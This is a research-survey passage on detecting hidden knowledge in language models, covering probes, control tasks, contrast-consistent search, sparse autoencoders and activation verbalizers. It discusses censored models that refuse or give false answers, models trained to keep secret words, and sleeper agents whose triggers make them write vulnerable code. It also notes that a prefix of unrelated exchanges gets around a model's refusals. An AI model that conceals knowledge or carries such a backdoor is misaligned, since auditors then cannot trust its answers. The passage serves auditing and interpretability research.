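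One check is to compare the count of right answers with the counts of wrong answers of the same kind. Suppose the Taboo model from the earlier example gives "tree", its secret word, in 20 of 1,000 answers. If it also gives "river" 22 times and "house" 18 times, "tree" does not stand out from the wrong answers. Another check is to ask a model that lacks the knowledge. For a planted secret, the experimenter can use the same model before the training that planted it. If that model gives "tree" 19 times in 1,000, the 20 hits are not evidence of hidden knowledge. If it gives "tree" only once, chance would almost never produce so large a difference.

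For facts learned in ordinary training, no such earlier model exists, so we have to rely more on the pattern of wrong answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names. The correct one, Frederick Forsyth, came up once, and a wrong one came up four times. Forsyth is a famous thriller writer, so a model that knew only the book's genre might sometimes name him. Asking the model who wrote an invented thriller would show how often it guesses Forsyth from the genre alone.

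Other rare correct answers are harder to dismiss as lucky guesses. When asked 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the same model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. Random guessing among Welsh towns would have produced more variety. But the model also answered Pierre Trudeau 4 times in 30 when asked which French Canadian became prime minister in 1968, and there are only a handful of plausible candidates, so those answers could be guesses.

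Gekhman and colleagues reduced the chance of lucky guesses by asking about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess. Even so, 1,000 samples per question included a correct answer for about 44 percent of the questions, while the models' default answers, produced by taking the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), were correct for only 21 percent. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain some of the correct answers that neither greedy decoding nor their probe selected.

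### From rare answers to missing ones

Orgad and colleagues wanted to know whether they could identify the right answer from a model's activations when most of its replies were wrong. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at an answer's tokens, whether that answer was correct. They used the probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers to each question, and compared that answer with the model's default answer. They also grouped the questions by how the 30 answers were spread. In one group, the same wrong answer made up at least half of the 30, but the right one appeared at least once.

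On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's choices were 30 to 40 points more accurate than the default in some groups. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate an incorrect one. But the way they formed the groups exaggerates the probe's gain. A group defined by a dominant wrong answer is bound to have a poor default, so almost any other way of choosing will do better.

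Their results for the base version of Mistral-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, show how much this matters. On trivia questions where one wrong answer dominated the 30 answers but at least one was correct, the default was right 3 percent of the time, a random pick from the 30 was right 20 percent, and the probe 27 percent. Across all trivia questions, the probe was right 62 percent of the time, slightly below the default (63 percent) and the most frequent answer (65 percent). On arithmetic problems, the probe was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the most frequent answer and 25 percent for the default. Probes trained on one kind of task rarely did better than the model's output probabilities on other kinds.

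The probe could choose only among answers that the model had given, so the experiment could not show that a model has knowledge that never appears in its answers. Thirty samples would also have been too few to show this. A later study by Gekhman and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, drew 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer by hand when it was missing.

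Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, using one wording for each. They measured knowledge by how often a score ranked correct answers above wrong ones. They compared an internal score from a linear probe on the activations with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges a proposed answer correct.

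The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so if the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40 percent gap would mean the probe ranked 70 percent correctly. It would not mean that 40 percent of the facts were hidden. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge a proposed answer, and this score is largely why Llama's gap was so small.

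One of their examples asks which company made the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them got three pairs right, since Gemma gave "BMW" a high probability. Asking Gemma to judge each answer got five right, and the probe got all eight. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma sometimes produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

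For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the candidates. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share fell to 7.2 percent when they also required the computed probability of generating the answer to be below 1 percent. If the model could have generated these answers, choosing the answer the probe ranked highest would have raised accuracy from 24 to 32 percent.

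This is good evidence that sampling can miss information that a probe finds, but it has several weaknesses. A different wording might have produced some of the missing answers. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training. A classifier trained on the three external scores might close part of the gap, and it would still count as external under Gekhman and colleagues' definition. The added answers came from a database, while the wrong candidates came from the model, so the probe might have favored the added answers because they named real people or companies. Adding the correct answer to a different question of the same type would test this, since the probe should rank that answer low if its scores track correctness.

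### Asking censored models for facts

The trivia questions give a model no reason to withhold an answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do withhold answers. It tests open-weight models from Chinese developers on politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused or made false claims, but sometimes answered truthfully.

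Casademunt and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate the questions. They paired the 90 test questions with more than 1,500 facts taken from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship. They drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and a separate language model marked whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. The table gives the results of plain repeated asking, without extended reasoning for the two smaller Qwen models.

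| Model | Facts stated in one answer | Stated more often than contradicted in ten | Contradicted more often than stated in ten | Never came up in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.1% | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 41.3% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 28.3% |
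| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

Asking a model ten times brought out far more facts than asking once. The table understates the gain, because a fact that a model stated twice and contradicted three times counts as contradicted. The share of facts that a model stated at least once therefore lies between the second column of figures and the share that came up at all. That range is 69 to 91 percent for Qwen3-32B and 26 to 51 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

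DeepSeek's figures also show that an average rate can't be used in the formula for $n$ answers. If every fact had the same 14.8 percent chance of appearing in an answer, 80 percent of the facts would appear at least once in ten answers. At most 51 percent did. Some facts must therefore appear often and others almost never, and more samples would mostly repeat the frequent ones. An experimenter who claims that a model hides a particular fact needs to count how often that fact appears in the model's answers.

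In Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, false versions outnumbered true ones for 44 percent of the facts, and true versions outnumbered false ones for only 27 percent, so an auditor with no answer key who believed the more frequent version would usually be misled. A model can also guess some facts without knowing them. One question asks for symbols that people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, and the correct answers include candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters built. A model that knew nothing about the protests might well guess candles, but it would be very unlikely to guess the statue.

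Casademunt and colleagues started with a pool of 960 questions and picked those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, so these percentages don't describe how the models handle Chinese politics in general. Because they scored a refusal as better than a false claim, the selection favored questions that drew false claims. The facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which explains that model's near-perfect score.

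A model that gives a false answer may still judge it correctly. Casademunt and colleagues showed the two smaller Qwen models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, for which chance is 50 percent. Qwen3-32B scored 86 percent, and a linear probe on its activations scored 71 percent. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both methods scored 83 percent. The probe took less compute to run, but it found nothing that could not be learned by asking the model this way. The scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. When each model was asked instead whether its own last response had been inaccurate, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B's to 34 percent.

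### Hidden from which observer

Whether a fact is hidden depends on what the observer is allowed to do. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) on whether models can report how they make decisions. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options, such as two apartments, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five features of the options, using randomly drawn weights. The training data contained thousands of choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature, and their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices.

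An observer who saw only the conversation in which a model reported its weights could not have worked them out, but one who could ask the model for many choices could estimate them by regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues therefore say that the model has privileged access relative to an observer limited to a single context, but not relative to one who can sample its choices.

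The number of facts an observer gets from the censored models can depend heavily on how they ask. One answer from DeepSeek-R1 reveals about 15 percent of the facts. Over ten answers, DeepSeek states 26 percent of them more often than it contradicts them. Casademunt and colleagues also started a conversation with 16 unrelated questions and truthful answers, then asked the sensitive question ten times. The share rose to 92 percent. The added conversation contained none of the facts, so DeepSeek must have already had them. A probe that read one of these facts from DeepSeek's activations would have found something hidden from a casual user, but not from an auditor who tried this prompt.

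The amount of computation each tool takes also matters when an auditor chooses between them. Singh and colleagues discuss a proposal by Song and colleagues (2025) that a model's report on itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation or less. The same standard is useful for probes. Drawing 1,000 answers takes far more computation than reading the activations from one, so a probe can be worth using even when sampling would eventually bring out the same fact. In that case the probe would save computation, but the claim that it found hidden knowledge would still fail.

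### Why the fact did not come out

A model may omit a fact from one answer by chance but state it readily in others. On average, Qwen3-32B mentioned 45 percent of the facts per answer, and many of those missing from one answer appeared in another. Sampling more answers is enough to reveal this kind of omission.

In other cases the model has learned to decline. DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer 16 percent of the time, and 38 percent of its answers contradicted at least one fact. The best evidence that a model is declining is that it states the facts after a change of context that gives it no information about the subject, as happened with the 16 unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues found that even ordinary chat questions, unrelated to truthfulness, made Qwen's later answers more honest. They suggest that a context full of earlier exchanges weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

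A model may also be unable to retrieve a fact that it has stored. Gemma never named Volvo Buses, though nothing suggests that its training discouraged it from doing so. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that such failures are common. The strongest of its 13 models had encoded more than 95 percent of the facts tested, so most of their remaining errors were failures of recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can repair some of these failures. Rewarding models for their own rare correct answers made them recall those facts reliably, without teaching them new ones. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it offers little help with an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts.

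A probe can find a fact in the activations whether the model is declining to state it or failing to recall it, so an auditor looking for concealment needs to tell the two apart. One way is to ask about equally obscure facts on neutral subjects. If the model recalls those easily, poor recall probably doesn't explain its silence on the sensitive ones. Letting the model reason before it answers gives another clue, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that reasoning helps with recall. On the censored questions, reasoning raised the share of facts Qwen3-32B stated over ten answers from 69 to 74 percent, and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 27 to 22 percent. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in the figures, which fits models that decline to state the facts better than models that cannot recall them.

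## Random controls for trained classifier probes

A classifier probe can learn the task from its labelled examples instead of detecting what the target model knows. A correct answer may therefore come from the probe itself, even if the transcript gives no clue to the fact and the model never states it.

A probe can score well without finding hidden knowledge by memorising which label goes with which input. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label activations at the word "walk" as "verb", whatever role the word plays in its sentence. A probe can also follow a surface feature of the text, like the wording cues that let Garg's word-counting reader match the probes for user attributes. In both cases, the activations only have to convey the text. Random controls test for this by scrambling the labels, the target model's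 weights or the probe's direction, and checking how much of the score remains.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorisation. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task uses the same sentences and activations but makes the correct tags arbitrary:

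1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the frequencies of the tags in the real data.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the new labels and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

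If "light" is randomly assigned the past-tense verb tag, it keeps that tag whether the sentence is about a lamp or a suitcase. A probe can do well on new sentences only by identifying the word from its activation and recalling the word's tag. The tags have to be consistent because if Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new one for each occurrence, no probe could have predicted the tags in new sentences, however well it memorised.

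Suppose a test set has four equally common tags and 1,000 words, 900 of which also occurred in training. On the control task, a perfect memoriser would get the 900 right and guess a quarter of the other 100 correctly, scoring 92.5 percent. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real tags and 90 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. It can memorise the tags of almost all the training words, so its score on the real tags may depend little on grammatical information in the activations. A probe that scores 94 percent and 55 percent has a selectivity of 39 points. It is much worse at memorising, so its score on the real tags is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

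Hewitt and Liang found differences of this kind on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is more accurate than the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than 21 points on random tags. Its extra capacity served almost entirely to memorise tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of that capacity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off units during training, did not help, and the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity with it was 4.1.

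Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe used the intended property or something else. Low selectivity doesn't show that the activations lack the information. High accuracy on random labels can have more than one cause. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the model, and reports an accuracy of 74 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap makes it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The random-tag score depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activations, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations.

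For most claims about hidden knowledge, the danger is that a probe will exploit something other than individual words, so the experimenter has to decide what that might be and design the control to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUC gap of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't account for the probes' whole score. For a lie detector trained on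 a dataset where the lies were mostly about money, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels within each topic.

Numerical facts need a slightly different measure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographic knowledge, permutes the correct values at random ten times and computes the share of the control's error that the real probe removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on real values}}{\text{error on permuted values}}$$

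If a probe misplaces cities by 500 kilometres on average and the control misplaces them by 2,000, the result is 0.75. When the test cities are not in the training data, this control shows how well a probe would do by chance, but it cannot measure memorisation.

### Untrained networks

An experimenter can also run the same sentences through a network of similar design with random weights, then train the same kind of probe on its activations using the real labels. Hewitt and Liang tried this with an untrained network that read ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on its activations tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly, compared with 97.2 percent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 percent on its second.

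A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still turns the same input into the same activations, and different inputs into different ones. The activations therefore keep much of the information in the text, and the probe can learn the tags from its labels. If the probe scores high on random weights, the text and the labels are almost enough for the task. Like a tie between a verbalizer and a reader, this result removes evidence that the trained network learned grammar but doesn't show that it didn't.

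Selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, although the probes' accuracies on real tags were almost equal. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the second layer relied less on word identity and more on something ELMo had learned from context. A harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, also separated the networks. The simplest probe scored 79.9 percent on the untrained network, and 89.7 and 84.5 percent on ELMo's two layers.

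The control is easier to interpret for facts such as which sport an athlete plays. A network with random weights cannot have stored that fact. If a probe on its activations beats chance for athletes who were not in the training data, the athletes' names or the surrounding text must contain clues to the sport.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without giving the probe any labels to learn from. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$), and record the activations. From each activation they subtract the average for its group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word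 "Yes". The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 twice has a loss of 1.45. The probe's answer to the question is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a text other than truth would be consistent in this way.

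Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after an adjustment for models that favoured one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The result closest to showing hidden knowledge came from starting the prompt with questions that had been given wrong answers. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

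CCS sorts answers into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle, but in their experiments they tried both options on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. Under the misleading prompts, a probe that tracked the wrong answers the prompt encouraged would therefore score as high as one that tracked the truth, once its groups were swapped. The result shows that UnifiedQA's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones, but not that the probe had found the answers the model believed.

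### Random directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) tested how much training without labels helped CCS by scoring probes with random directions in the same way as trained ones. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75 percent accuracy.

Scoring keeps the better of the two options, which explains only a little of why random probes beat 50 percent. On 400 questions, the usual size of Burns and colleagues' test sets, it would raise the accuracy of random guessing to only about 52 percent. The rest must come from the activations. On these datasets, the activations for true and false answers lie far enough apart that many random directions separate them fairly well.

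Roger's control showed that 50 percent was the wrong baseline for CCS. Collin Burns agreed in a reply to the post, but pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent, as CCS did in some of these cases, cuts the errors to a fifth. He also took the success of random directions as further evidence that the distinction between right and wrong answers is prominent in the activations. A high random score thus means that some of CCS's accuracy is due to the activations rather than the search method. This weakens a claim that CCS is good at finding truth, but not a claim that the answers are represented.

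Roger also trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For a probe trained on all the datasets with UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 percent. CCS had therefore not found a unique direction for truth, and Burns said he had never claimed that it had. But the 20 directions may all represent the same distinction. If true answers lie at (1, 1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates sorts them perfectly. Consistent with this, both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about chance when Roger removed the single direction running from the average false answer to the average true one.

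The loss on new questions was more damaging to the original argument. It was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4. CCS could classify new answers accurately while giving inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, so consistency may not be the reason it works. Burns gave this less weight because he sees CCS as a way of sorting answers into two groups and cares mainly about whether the groups are right.

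### Finding the most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. Take a property $h(q)$ that is 1 if the question has an odd number of letters and 0 otherwise. Let a probe answer $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss is

$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h,1-h)^2 = 0$$

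and its answer to each question is $h$. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it only reports whether the number of letters is odd. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, because a linear probe can use only the features that the activations make available. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by asking whether film reviews were positive or negative and adding "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random,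 and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Another experiment described Alice's general attitude without stating her answers. In a talk also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one of the researchers explains that Alice is an anti-capitalist who always answers questions about companies wrongly and all other questions correctly. About half of the CCS probes learned her answers.

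The activations in these experiments still separated positive from negative reviews, only less prominently than they separated Alice's opinions. The results therefore undermine the inference that a consistent direction represents the model's knowledge, but they don't show that Chinchilla lacked the answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this inference relies on an assumption about what remains after the averages are subtracted. The subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the word "Yes" or "No", and CCS relies on truth being the next most prominent.

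Training a probe on labels can direct it to a less prominent feature. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and finds that linear probes on the middle layers usually recover what the model knows, regardless of what it outputs. Using labels brings back the problem of memorisation, but experimenters can test for it with random labels and new subjects. They can also add random opinions like Alice's to the test prompts and check whether the probe's answers follow them.

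### A detector for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic took an intermediate approach, using one question with known answers but no examples of the harmful behaviour. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then do something harmful, such as writing vulnerable code or insulting the user. Anthropic built linear detectors from pairs of texts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and "no", and some predicted harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The detectors could not have memorised the trigger or the behaviour, because the pairs contained neither.

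Such a high score has two possible explanations. The model may represent its harmful behaviour as dangerous, so that the meaning of the question matters, or the activations for prompts with and without the trigger may lie so far apart that many directions separate them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing two controls, detectors built from unrelated questions, such as whether the sky is blue, and random directions. If only questions about danger work, that supports the first explanation. If the controls work about as well, the detector may still be useful for these models, but its success is not evidence that they represent their behaviour as dangerous.

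Anthropic's own account makes the second explanation plausible. Anthropic says the detectors succeed because whether a prompt will trigger harmful behaviour is "linearly represented with high salience", and Roger had shown that random directions can do well when a distinction is prominent. The detectors may also be responding to the trigger itself, since it is part of the text. Running the same detector on the model before its sleeper-agent training would test this. If the detector separated the prompts there too, it would be responding to the trigger's wording and not to a plan to misbehave.

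### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for many features at once, without labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of directions $d_j$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training keeps most of the strengths $z_j$ at zero. Ideally, each dictionary entry, called a latent, would correspond to one concept. An auditor could then look for a latent that is active when the model deceives someone, without first training a probe on examples of deception.

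To find out what a latent responds to, researchers usually give the texts that activate it most strongly to a language model and ask for a description. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict where else the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. Descriptions often scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models, especially with larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each occurrence of a word with a new random one.

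The noise destroyed the identity of words, which random weights leave intact. In one of the randomised models, a latent responded to the word "small", and the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size. Such a description can predict the latent's activity well, even though the latent only detects a word. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that their untrained network's activations identified the words well enough for a probe to tag them.

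Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. The standard score did not reflect this difference between trained and random models.

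Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others. The autoencoders reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in these activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions.

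On activations from Gemma 2 2B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. The partly random autoencoders scored close to the trained ones on how well descriptions of latents predicted their activity (0.87 against 0.90), classifying texts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. But the results depended on which parts were random, as the table shows for reconstruction and editing.

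| Version of the autoencoder | Share of variation reproduced | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Rule for when latents are active fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that comes closest to full training could learn a great deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction chosen by training, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's activations, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's high scores are therefore weaker evidence against the metrics than those of the versions with fixed random parts.

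The test that classified texts with a single latent is more worrying. With directions fixed at random, one kind of autoencoder scored 0.70, the same as its fully trained counterpart. The test uses labelled examples to pick, from a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the one that best separates two kinds of text. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in a dictionary that large will match a concept by chance. The score can therefore come from using the labels to pick a latent, even though the autoencoder was trained without them.

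Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. say that their results expose weak metrics and do not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing. This is fair, because a metric that gives trained and random versions the same score provides no evidence about either. The next step is to find a measure on which random versions do badly, such as the spread over tokens, and see how the trained version does. But claims that relied on the weak metric still lack support. A latent called a deception feature because its description scores 0.9 may respond only to words about lying. To rule that out, a researcher could check that the latent is active when the model deceives someone without using such words, and inactive when the model discusses lying honestly.

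## Removing, randomizing or swapping the activations a verbalizer reads

Random labels measure how much a classifier probe can learn from its training examples. A verbalizer needs other controls because it is a language model that had already learned a great deal before it was trained to read activations. That earlier training may have included the fact in question, and the wording of the question may suggest the answer. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues give the example of asking an oracle, "is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" If the oracle answers yes, they can't tell whether the answer came from the activations or from its earlier training.

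Vague answers add to the problem because a grader may accept them even if the oracle has read nothing from the activations. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any arithmetic problem. When Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of written reasoning, a language model grader classified 49.4 percent of the answers as vague or generic.

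To measure how much an answer owes to the activations, an experimenter keeps the verbalizer, the question and the grading the same and replaces only the activation. If $a$ is the correct answer to question $q$, $h$ the real activation and $h'$ the replacement, the activation's contribution is

$$\text{gain} = P(a \mid q, h) - P(a \mid q, h')$$

averaged over many questions. An oracle that answers "tree" in 60 percent of runs with the real activation and 45 percent with the replacement has a gain of 15 points. What those 15 points mean depends on what the replacement leaves in place.

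### Six replacement inputs

| Replacement | What the verbalizer still has | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question and its own knowledge | Receiving an activation changed the answer |
| Mean activation over many texts | The above, plus whatever the target's activations have in common | The answer depends on more than a typical activation |
| Random vector of the same length | The question, its own knowledge and a disturbance of the usual size | The direction of the vector matters |
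| Activation from another transcript of the same kind | A realistic activation with the same general topic and format | The answer depends on this transcript |
| Activation from unrelated text | A realistic activation, plus anything the target carries into every text | The answer depends on what the transcript is about |
| Activation from the same text, run through a model that lacks the fact | Everything the text reveals | The target's own knowledge contributed |

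Removing the activation is the easiest control to run. With an activation oracle, the experimenter can leave the placeholder tokens in the prompt and add nothing to them. But an oracle that always received activations in training may respond like an ordinary chat model when it gets none. Its score can then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the activation contained.

The mean activation is closer to what the verbalizer usually receives, so it elicits the verbalizer's default answer. The experimenter should compute it from a model without the secret, because fine-tuning may shift all of a model's activations in the same direction, and averaging would preserve that shift.

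A random vector should have the same length as a real activation, or the verbalizer may respond to the difference in length. Activation oracles ensure this, because the formula that Karvonen and colleagues use rescales every vector before adding it. But a random direction still resembles nothing in the verbalizer's training, so the verbalizer may produce gibberish or nothing at all. Suppose an oracle answers "tree" for every real activation from a guessing game, whatever the secret word is, and returns an empty answer for noise. On games where the word is "tree", it would score 100 points higher with real activations than with noise, even though it can't tell one secret from another.

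Shuffling real activations would expose this oracle, because it would answer "tree" just as often when given the activation from one game and graded against the secret word of another. Shuffling also catches vague answers, because a statement that fits every arithmetic problem scores as well with the wrong activation as with the right one. Shuffling is a stricter test than noise because the verbalizer receives the kind of input it was built for and can still produce a fluent, plausible answer.

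*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this idea to a set of models, each with a different planted word, by counting how often each word appears in a verbalizer's readings of the other models. These false mentions were rare except for two generic words, "book" and "song". Among models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the readings of models with other planted words. Each reading consisted of four samples and counted if any of them contained the word, so a 12 percent chance per sample would produce that rate. An experimenter who tested only the "book" model would have overestimated how well the verbalizer worked.

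Shuffling activations between transcripts from the same Taboo model may not change the verbalizer's answer, because all the activations may contain the same secret, such as "tree". The experimenter therefore needs models with different secrets. A correct answer from activations on unrelated text is also ambiguous. It could be a guess, or it could reflect traces of the secret that fine-tuning left in all of the model's activations. Running the same text through the model from before fine-tuning distinguishes these explanations.

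Only the last control in the table, which runs the same hints through a model that has no secret word, keeps the text's content intact. An oracle that recovers the hints and solves the riddle itself will solve it again under this control, so the gain disappears. Noise and shuffled activations do not reveal such an oracle.

Even a large gain shows only that the answer depends on the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. If a verbalizer always wrote "banana" for activations about taxes and "river" for activations about chess, its descriptions would be easy to match to the activations but false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's verbalizer, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than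 the verbalizer did.

### Facts about invented people

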